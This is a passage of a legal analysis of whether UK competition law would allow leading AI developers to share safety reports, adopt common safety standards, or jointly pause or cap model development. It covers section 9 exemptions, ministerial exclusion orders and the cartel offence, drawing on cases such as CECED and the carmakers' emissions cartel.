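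The consumer group Which? was more cautious. In its response, *CMA consultation on Draft guidance*, it thought the CMA had largely struck the right balance, and warned against weakening competition law in ways that hurt consumers. That danger is greater in AI. A developer's exaggerated claims about a catastrophe are much harder to disprove than a supermarket's exaggerated carbon savings, which can be checked with measurements and simple calculations. The companies asking for the concession would also be the main source of evidence about the risk. If AI qualified, makers of medicines or weapons could make a fairly good argument for the same treatment.

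These objections are strong against a general exception for "AI safety", because the phrase could cover anything from biological weapons to offensive chatbot replies. They are weaker against a narrow rule for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, if somebody other than the developers set the target. Under the climate guidance, a well-established national or international target is enough, even if it is not in statute. The government could publish a maximum rate at which a model's safeguards may fail in a standard test, and the CMA could then count the benefits to everyone in the UK from agreements that helped developers to meet it. It would still be difficult to put a monetary value on each failure, but the developers would no longer be deciding both which danger to address and how much protection to provide.

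## Would a joint pause or capability cap be lawful?

Agreement D, in which the leading developers jointly pause or accept a capability cap, is more likely to break UK competition law than any of the other model agreements. A general promise to stop building better models would probably be a restriction by object and would be hard to exempt. A short pause would have a better chance of being lawful if a failed safety test triggered it and it covered only models with a particular dangerous ability. No UK court or authority has considered either kind of agreement, so these conclusions are inferences from cases about other products.

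### Is a pause a restriction by object?

A pause in releases limits production, and a pause in training limits technical development, so both match examples in section 2(2)(b). Either would probably also limit investment, another listed example, since developers buy much of their computing power to train new models. The developers could still make their opponent prove that the pause harmed competition, unless a court classed it as a restriction by object.

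A court would first examine the terms of the pause. The CMA interprets the category narrowly, but authorities and courts have already included agreements to limit output or sales, and payments to a competitor to delay launching a rival product. Developers in a joint pause do not pay each other, but each delays in return for something valuable, namely its rivals' promise to delay too.

The developers' good intentions would give them only limited protection. According to the CMA, an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also has another aim, and the parties' intentions are relevant but not decisive. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors planned to reduce overcapacity, with the companies that stayed in the industry paying others to leave. They said they were rescuing an industry in crisis, but the EU Court of Justice still treated the plan as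 a restriction by object. Because the judgment predates Brexit, UK courts must normally follow it.

The developers have a better argument from context. In *Budapest Bank* (2020), the EU Court said that there must be reliable experience of a kind of agreement before anyone can treat it as inherently harmful, and nobody has experience of pauses meant to prevent an AI disaster. The CMA will also consider an agreement's pro-competitive effects at this stage if the parties can show that those effects are significant and specific to the agreement. An opponent would reply that courts have plenty of experience of rivals agreeing to produce less, and that a lower risk of disaster benefits the public but doesn't improve competition. The developers could also cite *Deckers*, in which a restrictive purpose was not enough, but their main problem is what the agreement restricts.

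The answer depends largely on what the developers promise. An open-ended cap on new models' general ability would almost certainly be a restriction by object. A promise not to release models that give substantial help with biological weapons is closer to a product safety standard, since few customers want that help, though some medical researchers may. A two-week halt while every developer repairs the same vulnerability is also very different from a cartel. A court would probably want proof of anticompetitive effects before finding these narrower promises unlawful.

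That proof would not be difficult for a broad pause, because customers would have had better models sooner without it. The CMA treats slower innovation and later products as harm to competition in its guidance on joint research. The classification would still matter if UK courts followed *Superleague*, which rules out the legitimate-objective argument for restrictions by object.

### Carmakers that agreed not to do better

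In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding to limit the development of a technology. *Uncharted legal territory?* (Hornkohl and Jorna, 2021) calls this the first fine for collusion over technical development alone.

Diesel cars emit nitrogen oxides, which carmakers can remove by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust gas. EU law set minimum standards for these emissions in 2007, and engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to develop systems that would satisfy them. Between June 2009 and October 2014, the companies also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and they exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. A car with a small tank can use a lot of AdBlue only if its owner refills it often.

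The Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said the companies had the technology to clean better than the law required, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). DieselNet quotes the Commission as saying that their agreement on tanks and refills removed uncertainty about whether a rival would exceed the legal standard. The Commission classified the agreement as a restriction by object, so the companies' claim that they had never implemented it was no defence.

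BMW complained that the Commission was breaking new legal ground, and the Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was novel. Volkswagen still had to pay €502 million and BMW €372 million. Daimler had full immunity under the Commission's leniency programme, which saved it about €727 million.

Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* reports that Vestager warned companies not to coordinate to "limit the full potential of any type of technology". A capability cap fits that description very closely. An important difference is that the carmakers held back a feature that protected the public, whereas AI developers would hold back one that endangers it. But this is mainly an argument about the agreement's benefits, and the Act ordinarily deals with such arguments under section 9.

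The European Commission's competition department also told the carmakers which of their other joint work it saw no reason to investigate. Its letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), mentions a decision to concentrate joint development on liquid systems, which left each company free to develop other technologies. It also mentions jointly drafted quality requirements for parts, which were minimums that each company could exceed. By analogy, AI developers could concentrate their joint research on one kind of safeguard, as long as each remained free to work on others and to release whatever it built.

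### Washing machines that could no longer be sold

The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) is much more encouraging for developers. Competition lawyers call it *CECED*, after the association of appliance makers that applied for it. Manufacturers with about 90% of the European market, and later 95%, had agreed to stop making or importing the least efficient washing machines, broadly those in categories D to G of the EU's energy label.

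The Commission found that this too was a restriction by object. The manufacturers gave up their freedom to make machines they had been selling, and customers lost some choice. The agreement would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995, although the machines concerned made up only 10–11% of sales in 1997. Each manufacturer could also be certain that its rivals would not offer cheap, inefficient machines, which was valuable in a stagnant market.

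The Commission nevertheless exempted the agreement until the end of 2001. Bringing a machine up to the new minimum would add between €6.30 and €60 to the cost of making it, but buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months. The Commission also estimated that the benefit to society from reduced pollution would be more than seven times the extra amount buyers would pay. It thought this would give consumers a fair share of the benefits even if the buyers gained nothing.

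It then considered whether a milder measure would have worked. With only an industry-wide target, large retailers could have kept ordering inefficient machines. Information campaigns would not have been enough because buyers ignore the cost of pollution to other people. An eco-label would have rewarded the best machines without removing the worst ones.

AI developers could use much of this reasoning. It shows that a restriction by object can qualify for exemption, and that competitors may sometimes act together against a harm that their customers won't pay to prevent. But the washing machine makers withdrew their worst products when better ones were already in the shops, whereas a capability cap would keep the best products off the market without replacing them.

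#### What the two decisions are worth in the UK

*The Competition (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* impose a duty to have regard to Commission decisions. *CECED* is old enough for that duty to apply, unless the Commission has withdrawn it. The UK's legislation website marks its copy, the European Commission's *2000/475/EC* (2000), as revoked, but removing a decision from the UK statute book is probably not the same as the Commission withdrawing it. Even if the duty applies, a court need not follow the decision. *Sainsbury's v Mastercard*, which the lower courts must follow, is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that benefits to society could be enough without any benefit to buyers.

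The car emissions decision came about six months too late for section 60A, so UK courts and the CMA have no duty to consider it. The carmakers also settled, so they did not contest the reasoning. But the EU prohibition names technical development in almost the same words as section 2(2)(b), and the CMA's 2025 decision on car recycling also punished companies for agreeing not to compete above a legal minimum. The CMA would probably find the Commission's reasoning persuasive.

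### Four ways to organise a pause

The most developed proposal for a joint pause is a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023 under the name "coordinated pausing". As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, pauses work on similar models, and publishes no related research.
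3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, developers study the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once certain safety thresholds have been reached.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a joint pause, which differ in what obliges the developers to pause. Felstead assesses them under US antitrust law, but some of the answers are different under Chapter I.

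**Voluntary pausing.** In this version, developers don't promise to pause, but the public presses them to do so when a model fails a test. Felstead sees little legal risk in the US, where a claimant must prove an agreement and parallel conduct alone is not enough. UK law also covers concerted practices, so the third step needs care. Suppose Anthropic privately told OpenAI that an unreleased model had failed a test and would be late, and OpenAI then paused its own. A court would presume that this contact between competitors caused OpenAI's later conduct on the market. Anthropic could avoid most of this risk by publishing the danger it had found or reporting it through an intermediary.

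Developers may ignore calls for a voluntary pause, though. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead notes that no developer paused.

Under a **formal pact**, the developers sign a contract to have their models tested, to notify one another of failures and to pause. This is clearly an agreement, and a broad version would probably be a restriction by object. The pact's ban on publishing related research would count further against it, because it would also slow down universities and companies outside the pact. US law may be harsher. Felstead doubts that safety would count as a justification even if a US court would hear one, since the US Supreme Court once refused to let engineers use safety to defend a ban on competitive bidding. In the UK, the developers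 could at least argue for exemption under section 9, but the contract would be void if they failed.

Each developer could instead sign its own contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if its own model failed or if the auditor reported that a rival's had. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would make this easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failure would still hold back another company's product.

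Using separate contracts would probably make little difference to whether there is an agreement under Chapter I. Each developer would know that its rivals were making the same promise and would be unlikely to sign otherwise, so a court could easily infer a common will to pause. The auditor's independence would still help by keeping sensitive details from competitors. In *CECED*, the manufacturers sent their sales figures to an independent notary and saw only industry totals, and the Commission found that this exchange did not restrict competition.

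In each contract, a developer's promise to hold back its own model if it fails a test resembles Agreement C, the common safety standard. The promise to stop when a rival's model fails is much harder to justify, because it could hold back a safe model. The developers could replace this second promise with one to run the same test on their own similar models and pause only those that fail. This would keep most of the safety benefit, because models built in similar ways may well share a dangerous ability.

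**A pause required by law.** An agreement falls outside Chapter I to the extent that the parties make it to comply with a legal requirement (a later section covers this exclusion). Under the CMA's guidance, the requirement must come from UK law. A US statute would not protect an agreement between developers in Britain, but developers that each obeyed the statute separately would not have made an agreement. Developers could also campaign together for a UK law. The European Commission's competition department saw no reason to investigate the carmakers' common position on future emissions legislation, but it warned that companies must not use such work to coordinate their conduct on the market.

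### When does a public promise become coordination?

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did. That statement alone was probably not enough to create a concerted practice. It specified no model or date and depended on verification methods that did not yet exist, so rivals could learn little from it about Anthropic's next release. It was also addressed to governments and the public. No joint pause had followed, so there was no later conduct on the market. But according to Felstead, Anthropic also planned to organise conversations about coordination over the following months, and wanted to include other AI companies. Private conversations carry more legal risk than an essay, because participants can ask each other for details.

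Suppose Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next model until March if OpenAI did the same, OpenAI's chief executive replied "so will we", and both companies then waited. They would have removed each other's uncertainty about an important release and acted on that knowledge. A court could call this a concerted practice, or even an agreement, even though it all happened in public.

Parallel delays without such an exchange are much weaker evidence of coordination. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the EU Court decided that parallel conduct does not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. An incident like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 gives every developer the same reason to be careful, so several could easily slow down in the same month without coordinating. Emails between them about how long to wait would be strong evidence that they had coordinated.

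Some of the September statements carry more legal risk than others. Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators concerned who could inspect OpenAI's work and does not limit what the company may sell. His support for pacing the frontier was an opinion about policy. OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks could be more serious. The talks may have been harmless if they covered only how to test models, but if the companies discussed how quickly each would release its next model, an investigator could treat the public statements as evidence of a shared plan.

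OpenAI's charter contains an older conditional promise, the Assist Clause. As Felstead quotes it, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing alone, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the charter says it will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". The general promise is therefore less of a problem under Chapter I than any agreement that puts it into effect, because one of the few companies at the frontier would then be agreeing with a competitor to stop competing with it.

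### A narrow pause under section 9

The narrowest pause that might still be useful could work as follows. Independent auditors test frontier models for the ability to carry out a large cyberattack without human help. If a model has this ability, its developer pauses its training and release until adequate safeguards are in place, for 90 days at most. The auditors describe the danger to the other developers without identifying the model. Those developers have two weeks to test their own models and pause only the ones that fail. Developers may keep selling existing models and training others, and any developer can join the scheme.

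The developers would have to prove that the pause reduces harm. They could count the models that failed, record what they repaired during each pause, and show whether the repairs survived a second round of tests. OpenAI's incident would be more useful evidence here than for Agreement C, because the incident began during testing and this pause also applies before release. The developers would still need to show that their test would have given a warning in time. Their opponent could quote Anthropic's own institute, which warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

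The developers would have a fairly good case that a joint pause was **indispensable**. Anthropic's institute thought that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was ahead, and *CECED* shows why informing customers may not be enough when much of the harm falls on others. The pause's narrow design also avoids the objection that safe models would have to wait. The developers would need to justify the 90 days, and an auditor should be able to end a pause early.

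**Fair share** is the condition most likely to fail. A pause would harm customers immediately and in ways that are easy to document, while its benefit is a lower probability of an attack that might never have happened. Buyers of efficient washing machines got their money back through lower electricity bills, but a business waiting for a better model has no comparable saving. Many of the people protected by the pause would not be customers, and leaving them out can make the necessary reduction in risk impossible, as in the earlier break-even example.

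Developers might have a better chance of justifying an agreement that addressed cyberattacks, because companies that pay for AI models are also targets for hackers. The developers could try to show that the customers who wait for a model are largely the same companies that its misuse would have harmed. They would need data on how much cyberattacks cost those customers and how much the delay cost them. This would be difficult to get for cyberattacks, and harder still for a pandemic caused with the help of AI or a loss of human control over AI, where there are no past losses to measure.

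### Would enough competition remain?

Supporters of a pause can argue that the developers would still compete on price, speed, reliability and customer service. If several companies sold equally capable models, customers might choose the cheapest, and prices could fall. *CECED* gives this argument some support. The European Commission thought that fixing one characteristic of a product might increase competition on others, including price, and major retailers had said that price, brand image and technical features could matter more to buyers than energy efficiency. The wording of section 9 also helps, because the test is whether the parties could eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products, not whether they have stopped competing on one feature.

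The counterargument is that capability matters far more to AI than energy efficiency did to washing machines. Customers pay for a better model because it can do work that cheaper ones cannot, and developers spend enormous sums to build it before their rivals do. A lower price for an old model is little use to a laboratory whose problem only a new one can solve. Much would also depend on how a court defined the products. Plenty of competition would remain under a cap if the products were AI models in general, but if they were only models more capable than those already on sale, the parties would have agreed to supply none of them.

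The developers have the stronger argument on the 90-day pause. They can still release models that pass the test, so they can compete to build a more capable model that is also safe. The CMA's guidance on green agreements also allows a temporary loss of competition.

An open-ended cap is much harder to defend. Each developer would know that no other member could overtake it, so it could spend less on research or keep its prices high without the risk of losing customers to a member with a better model. Developers outside the agreement could restore some competitive pressure by building more capable models, but this would also reduce the cap's safety benefit.

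## Could ministers exclude an AI agreement from the Act?

Yes, Schedule 3 to the *Competition Act 1998* allows the Secretary of State, in practice the business secretary, to exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition by order. An AI agreement excluded this way would not have to meet the conditions of section 9, including the fair-share condition that a joint pause would probably fail. Ministers have made at least 13 of these "public policy exclusion orders" since 2006, for agreements on subjects including guided weapons, milk and Premier League football. None concerned AI or was meant to slow an industry's technical progress.

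### How the power works

Under paragraph 7 of the Schedule, the minister must be satisfied that there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy" why the prohibition ought not to apply. The Act does not define these words. The minister does not have to show that consumers will benefit or that a less restrictive agreement would fail, and does not need the CMA's consent.

The order can cover one agreement or every agreement of a particular description. The minister can limit it to specified circumstances, in practice by attaching conditions. Companies that break a condition lose the protection of the order and have to rely on the ordinary law. The minister can also declare that the prohibition is "deemed never to have applied", which makes past conduct lawful. The minister has similar powers over Chapter II, which covers the abuse of a dominant position.

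Parliament does not have to approve an order. The minister signs it and lays it before both Houses, and it remains law unless one of them objects within about 40 days. The process can be very fast. A minister signed the first groceries order of the pandemic at 1 p.m. on 27 March 2020 and laid it before Parliament at 2.30 p.m., and it took effect the next day.

Parliament's checks can come too late to matter. UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* (2022) shows that the period for objecting to a 2022 order on health services ended on 1 April, the day after the order expired. A 2021 order on carbon dioxide had been in force for about two months when a joint committee reported that it was defectively drafted, according to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021 Work package* (2021). The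 objection period had ended six weeks earlier.

### Weapons, submarines and fuel

The early orders mostly concerned defence. The *Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2006* covered agreements on maintaining and repairing the Royal Navy's surface warships. The *Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007* covered "complex weapons", meaning guided weapons other than torpedoes. A company could join "Team CW" if it had relevant skills and an agreement with the Secretary of State that named it as a member. Members' cooperation had to protect the UK's essential security interests and maintain or develop those skills, and it could restrict competition only in the market for these weapons and their supporting technology. The 2007 order excluded Chapter I and Chapter II. It had no expiry date, but ministers revoked it from 30 December 2011 and gave no reason in the *Competition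 Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) (Revocation) Order 2011*.

The *Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2008* let companies work together on building, maintaining and dismantling nuclear submarines, again to protect essential security interests. The Secretary of State chose the participants here too, and the order had no expiry date.

AI developers could cite these orders as evidence that security can be a compelling reason. But the government was buying the weapons and submarines itself, so it could judge whether the cooperation was worth the lost competition. If developers paused, millions of other customers would bear the harm.

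The *Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* covers a protocol between the Secretary of State and fuel companies on how to distribute fuel during an emergency shortage. Only the Secretary of State can activate the protocol, and it stays active only while the disruption lasts. During that time, the companies can make further agreements to carry it out, provided those agreements restrict competition only in the affected fuel market. The order itself has no expiry date.

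Ministers used it in autumn 2021, when some areas had petrol supply problems. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Panic at the pumps* (2021), reported that the business secretary had described it as part of a long-standing contingency plan that needed no new legislation.

### The pandemic orders

Ministers made six exclusion orders in 2020. They covered groceries (twice), dairy products, ferries to the Isle of Wight, and health services in England and in Wales.

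The first *Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* was meant to keep food and household goods available. Supermarkets could agree to limit what each customer bought, coordinate opening hours, lend each other staff and share information about stock, but not about costs or prices. They had to notify the Secretary of State of each agreement within 14 days, and the Secretary of State had to publish a register. The order applied retrospectively from 1 March 2020, and ministers revoked it on 8 October, according to the UK Government's *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)*. A second groceries order followed in December and expired at the end of March 2021, as the *Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Revocations) Order 2021* records.

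Dairy companies had too much milk, so the *Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* let them coordinate temporary cuts in production, as long as they did not aim to drive a supplier out of the market. They could also share information on surplus milk and spare processing capacity, but not on costs or prices. The order applied from 1 April 2020 and expired on 1 August.

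This order allowed the conduct most like Agreement D, because it let competitors agree to produce less, which would normally be a restriction by object. However, the dairy companies were cutting a surplus that nobody wanted to buy, whereas customers would want the models that a pause held back.

### Carbon dioxide and football

In 2021 high gas prices led CF Fertilisers to stop production. It was the main UK supplier of commercial carbon dioxide, which food processing, healthcare and the nuclear industry all needed. The government paid to restart production for three weeks and told the company and its three distributors to find a longer-term solution in that time. That meant discussing costs, prices and expected purchases, which the pandemic orders had forbidden. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide)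 (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2021) says they held these talks with the government's knowledge and agreement. Ministers then made the talks lawful retrospectively, on condition that any resulting purchase contracts ended by 31 January 2022.

A minister could in theory make an order excluding from the Act the talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held in 2026. But companies that start talking in the hope of an order take a risk, since no minister has to make one.

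The *Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* let the Premier League renew its contracts with Sky, BT, Amazon and the BBC for three seasons without an auction, provided the terms stayed substantially the same. The order excluded both Chapter I and Chapter II, applied retrospectively from 13 May 2021, and expired by the end of July 2025. The league asked for the order because the pandemic had caused heavy losses throughout football. Wiggin's *Government publishes Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order* (2021) explains that the government agreed after consultation, partly because the rights might have sold for less at auction.

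Ministers have accepted protecting an industry from a plausible fall in the price of its product as an "exceptional and compelling" reason. If that qualified, preventing an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network surely could too.

The most recent exclusion order is the *Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* order of 2022, which let hospitals share staff and divide services between them. It took effect on 9 March 2022 and expired 23 days later, but it also covered agreements made since 7 December 2021. UK Parliament's list of instruments made under the Act, *Competition Act 1998 Work packageable things*, includes the technology transfer order of 2026 but no later exclusion order.

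### Laws and treaties that require cooperation

Two other exclusions in the Schedule could help developers if Parliament or an international treaty required a pause.

Paragraph 5 excludes an agreement "to the extent" that the parties make it to comply with a legal requirement. The exclusion applies without a ministerial order. Suppose a new Act let a regulator order any developer to stop training a model for 90 days if the model failed a safety test. Developers that obeyed such an order separately would not need the exclusion, but they would need it if the new Act also required them to agree on a common testing procedure.

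Because of the words "to the extent", if the new Act required a 90-day pause and the developers agreed to wait 120 days, the extra 30 days would not be excluded. An agreement that the new Act merely permitted or encouraged would not be excluded either. Parliament could solve that problem by writing an express exclusion into the new Act.

Under paragraph 6, the Secretary of State may exclude an agreement if this is appropriate to avoid a conflict between the Act and an international obligation of the UK. The minister doesn't need exceptional and compelling reasons, and the order can again be retrospective. If the UK joined a treaty that required governments to let developers jointly enforce a limit on training, Chapter I might prohibit the joint enforcement, and a minister could remove the conflict by order. If the treaty instead required each government to impose the limit by law, the UK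 could pass a statute and rely on paragraph 5.

A joint declaration by heads of government would probably not be enough, because it creates no binding obligation. Paragraph 6 treats certain international arrangements on civil aviation as obligations once a minister has designated them, but has no similar provision for AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention would probably not help either, because it does not require developers to agree on anything with one another.

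### What an order for AI would need

The earlier orders are useful models for an order covering Agreement B (the exchange of incident and vulnerability reports) or a narrow version of Agreement D (the joint pause). The details below are suggestions, since no government has drafted such an order.

| | Agreement B | Agreement D |
|---|---|---|
| Order to adapt | The first groceries order | The fuel order, with limits from the dairy order |
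| Who can take part | Any developer that can keep the reports secure | Any developer that signs a protocol with the Secretary of State |
| What they can do | Share reports of attacks, failed safeguards and dangerous abilities, including in unreleased models | Stop training and releasing models that fail a named test |
| What they still cannot do | Share prices, costs, release dates or training plans | Hold back models that pass, agree on prices or try to exclude a rival |
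| When it applies | Until a fixed expiry date | After the Secretary of State activates the protocol, for up to 90 days |
| Checks | Notification within 14 days and a public register | The same, plus published reasons for activating the protocol |

An order for Agreement B would be fairly easy to write but hard to justify as exceptional, because developers can already share most vulnerability reports lawfully. It would be most useful for reports on unreleased models, which are riskier to share. The public register need not include details that would help attackers. Supermarkets had to give only the names of the parties, the nature and date of the agreement, and the groceries it concerned.

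Ministers have a separate power under section 3 of the *Competition Act 1998* to add permanent exclusions to the Schedule, mainly for agreements that do not generally harm competition. An agreement on routine vulnerability reports might qualify, but a joint pause would not.

For Agreement D, the fuel order is a better model than an order written during a crisis. The developers, the government and outside experts could settle the terms in advance, and a minister could then activate the pause within hours. Deciding what should trigger the pause is the hard part. Empty petrol stations are easy to see, but experts may dispute the tests of whether a model can carry out a large cyberattack by itself. The minister would need advice from somebody other than the developers, such as the AI Security Institute.

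The order would also have to define the market in which the developers could restrict competition. "AI models" would be far too broad, since developers could then cite a cyberattack test to hold back models that posed no such danger. "Models that have failed the test" would be safer. Ministers might also need to exclude the pause from Chapter II, in case a court decided that the developers jointly dominated the market and that the pause was an abuse.

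### How opponents could challenge it

A customer who wanted a delayed model, or a start-up that the developers had shut out, could ask the High Court to review the order, normally within three months. The judges would consider whether the minister had applied the right legal test, had a rational basis for the decision and followed a fair procedure, but not whether a pause was a good idea. Courts usually give ministers wide discretion on questions of security, so they would probably uphold an order based on independent tests. An order based only on the developers' own warnings would be easier to challenge, particularly if the minister had ignored evidence that the pause would do more harm than good.

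A claimant could also argue that a permanent risk is not "exceptional". This argument would be weak against a 90-day pause but better against an open-ended capability cap, although the submarine order had no expiry date either.

If the court quashed the order, the agreement could lose its protection from the beginning. Judges can limit such a ruling to the future, but developers could not count on that. If the order was retrospective, customers who already had a claim for damages might argue that the minister had taken away their property in breach of their human rights.

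Opponents may find it easier to argue that the agreement falls outside the order than to challenge the order's validity. A developer that missed the 14-day notification deadline, or mentioned a release date in a vulnerability report, could lose its protection. Mistakes in the order itself could also leave a developer unprotected. In September 2020 ministers had to make the *Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Amendment and Revocation) Order 2020* because of defects in four of the pandemic orders.

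### Is an order better than section 9?

An exclusion order would be much better for the developers, if they could get one. They would only have to show that their agreement fitted the order's terms, not that it met the four conditions of section 9. Customers could not claim damages under Chapter I for an excluded agreement, and Chapter I would not make it void, so the developers could enforce it against one another. The CMA's promise not to take action against climate agreements offers neither protection.

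A minister can approve serious harm to competition without measuring it, which is a drawback for the public. The government prepared full impact assessments for the fuel order and the defence orders, but not for the first groceries order, the football order or the carbon dioxide order. It held no formal consultation on the carbon dioxide order, but involved the affected companies in developing it. The government admitted that companies might learn how their competitors operated, but decided that a shortage would be worse. That was probably right for an order lasting a few months, but the same process would be a poor way to approve a capability cap, because the developers would help to write the rules and their customers might never be consulted.

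Ministers or their successors could also revoke an order after a developer had stopped an expensive training run in reliance on it. And an order only permits cooperation. If one leading developer refused to join the pause, the others could not force it to, whereas a statute could bind them all.

Simmons & Simmons argued that exclusion orders suit short emergencies, and that a long-term problem such as climate change needs a change in the law itself. The same argument applies to AI. A standing protocol would be reasonable for a sudden danger, but a permanent system of common safeguards should have a statute that Parliament has debated.

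An independent regulator could also examine such agreements. In March 2026 Australia's competition regulator authorised fuel companies to coordinate their response to supply disruptions, on strict conditions and without any agreement on prices, according to InDaily Queensland's *Fuel companies warned to give Aussies fair go at bowser* (2026). The UK had a similar process before 2004, under which the Director General of Fair Trading decided that an emergency agreement between oil companies merited an individual exemption. In his decision, published by the UK Government, he reasoned that essential users would benefit directly and that consumers in general would benefit because emergency services and food suppliers had priority. That reasoning would be very helpful to AI developers, but they can no longer apply for such an exemption.

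An order would change only UK law, which is its biggest limitation. It would not stop the European Commission from fining the same developers, or American customers from suing them in California. The developers could limit their agreement to UK releases, but their models would still be available everywhere else and would be just as dangerous.

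## Could executives be prosecuted?

An executive who secretly agreed with a rival to keep a finished model from British customers could in principle be prosecuted for the "cartel offence", which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecution is much less likely if the companies announce the agreement, and an agreement to limit training abroad may not be an offence. A ban on acting as a company director is a more realistic risk.

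### What the offence covers

The offence, in section 188 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, applies only to individuals. A person commits it by agreeing with somebody else that at least two undertakings will do one of the following:

- fix prices
- limit or prevent the supply of a product or service in the UK
- limit or prevent the production of a product in the UK
- divide customers, or supplies to them, between the undertakings
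- rig bids.

An agreement on prices, supply or production is an offence only if it restricts both businesses and they operate at the same level of the supply chain. If OpenAI promises Anthropic that it will wait, and Anthropic promises nothing in return, nobody commits the offence. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002*, it makes no difference whether the businesses carry out the agreement or whether the individuals had authority to make it. Two heads of research could therefore commit the offence without telling their chief executives.

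Until April 2014 the prosecution also had to prove dishonesty, and a jury might well have refused to call an executive dishonest for sincerely trying to prevent a disaster. Parliament removed that requirement, so a good motive is no longer an answer to the charge.

The Crown Court can impose an unlimited fine as well as, or instead of, prison. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, only the CMA, the Serious Fraud Office or someone with the CMA's consent can prosecute. A customer angry about a delayed model would therefore need that consent to start a private prosecution. In Scotland, the public prosecution service decides whether to prosecute.

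### Does a joint pause fit the wording?

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI have each finished a new model, and their chief executives agree not to offer these models in the UK for six months. This version of Agreement D fits the offence closely, because it stops each company from supplying a service. The Act requires the agreement to limit both companies' supply of the same product or service, so the executives might argue that their models are different products. A court would probably reject that argument, because makers of any branded goods could say the same.

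A pause in training is harder to prosecute. The Act covers limits on production only if the production is in the UK, so it does not cover a promise to stop training a model in Texas. Google DeepMind is based in London, so the location of its training would matter. It is also unclear whether a model that customers use online is a "product", and the rule on production does not mention services.

Prosecutors could argue instead that an agreement not to train a model prevents its supply, because a model must be trained before it can be supplied. The defence could reply that the Act prohibits fixing prices "directly or indirectly" but does not use those words about limiting supply. That suggests Parliament meant to cover only direct limits on supply, though a court might think that stopping a product from being made is direct enough.

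A capability cap raises a further difficulty for prosecutors because it takes no existing product off the market. The Act does not say that the product must already exist, and "prevent" can naturally mean stopping something from going on sale for the first time. But prosecutors would have to identify what the cap would prevent the companies from supplying, which is hard when, unlike a finished model, the product has not been designed and the developers might never manage to build it. Prosecutors could argue that the service is AI models in general, but customers could still buy as much access to those as before, though not to better models.

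Courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. An executive is therefore probably safer agreeing to a cap on distant future models than to a short delay of a finished one. But the companies face more risk from the cap, because an open-ended cap is the version of Agreement D most likely to break Chapter I.

#### Agreements made abroad

Executives who make an agreement outside the UK can be prosecuted only if it is implemented at least partly in the UK. The explanatory notes suggest that an instruction sent into the UK by telephone or email might be enough. Two chief executives who agreed to a delay while in San Francisco could therefore face prosecution if one of them then emailed the London office to cancel the British launch.

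If every step took place in California, prosecutors would have to argue that not selling the model in Britain counted as implementing the agreement there. Since 2025, Chapter I has reached further than the criminal offence, because it also covers agreements implemented abroad that have a sufficient effect on UK trade. The CMA could therefore fine the companies for an agreement even if prosecutors could not charge their executives for making it.

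### Research, incident reports and standards

Agreement A, joint research on testing, does not involve anything on the list unless the partners add a promise about what they will sell.

Agreement B is outside the offence because sharing information is not agreeing to limit supply. The CMA's *Cartel Offence Prosecution Guidance* (2014) explains that the offence does not cover conduct short of an agreement. Giving a competitor confidential information about future prices is not an offence by itself, although it may be evidence of one. An executive who told a rival a launch date might involve both companies in a concerted practice, but would not commit the offence without also agreeing with the rival to do something on the list.

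Agreement C is outside the offence if each developer can choose whether to follow the standard. But if the developers bind themselves not to release any model until a laboratory has tested it for sixty days, each of them prevents its own supply for that period. Read literally, section 188 covers that agreement, even if the tests are sensible.

A prosecution would still be unlikely. The CMA says it will focus on cases where the harm is obvious without detailed assessment, and the effects of a safety standard would need a lot of assessment. But a policy on prosecutions protects developers less than an exclusion in the Act, which they can obtain by placing an advertisement.

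### Why an open pause is safer

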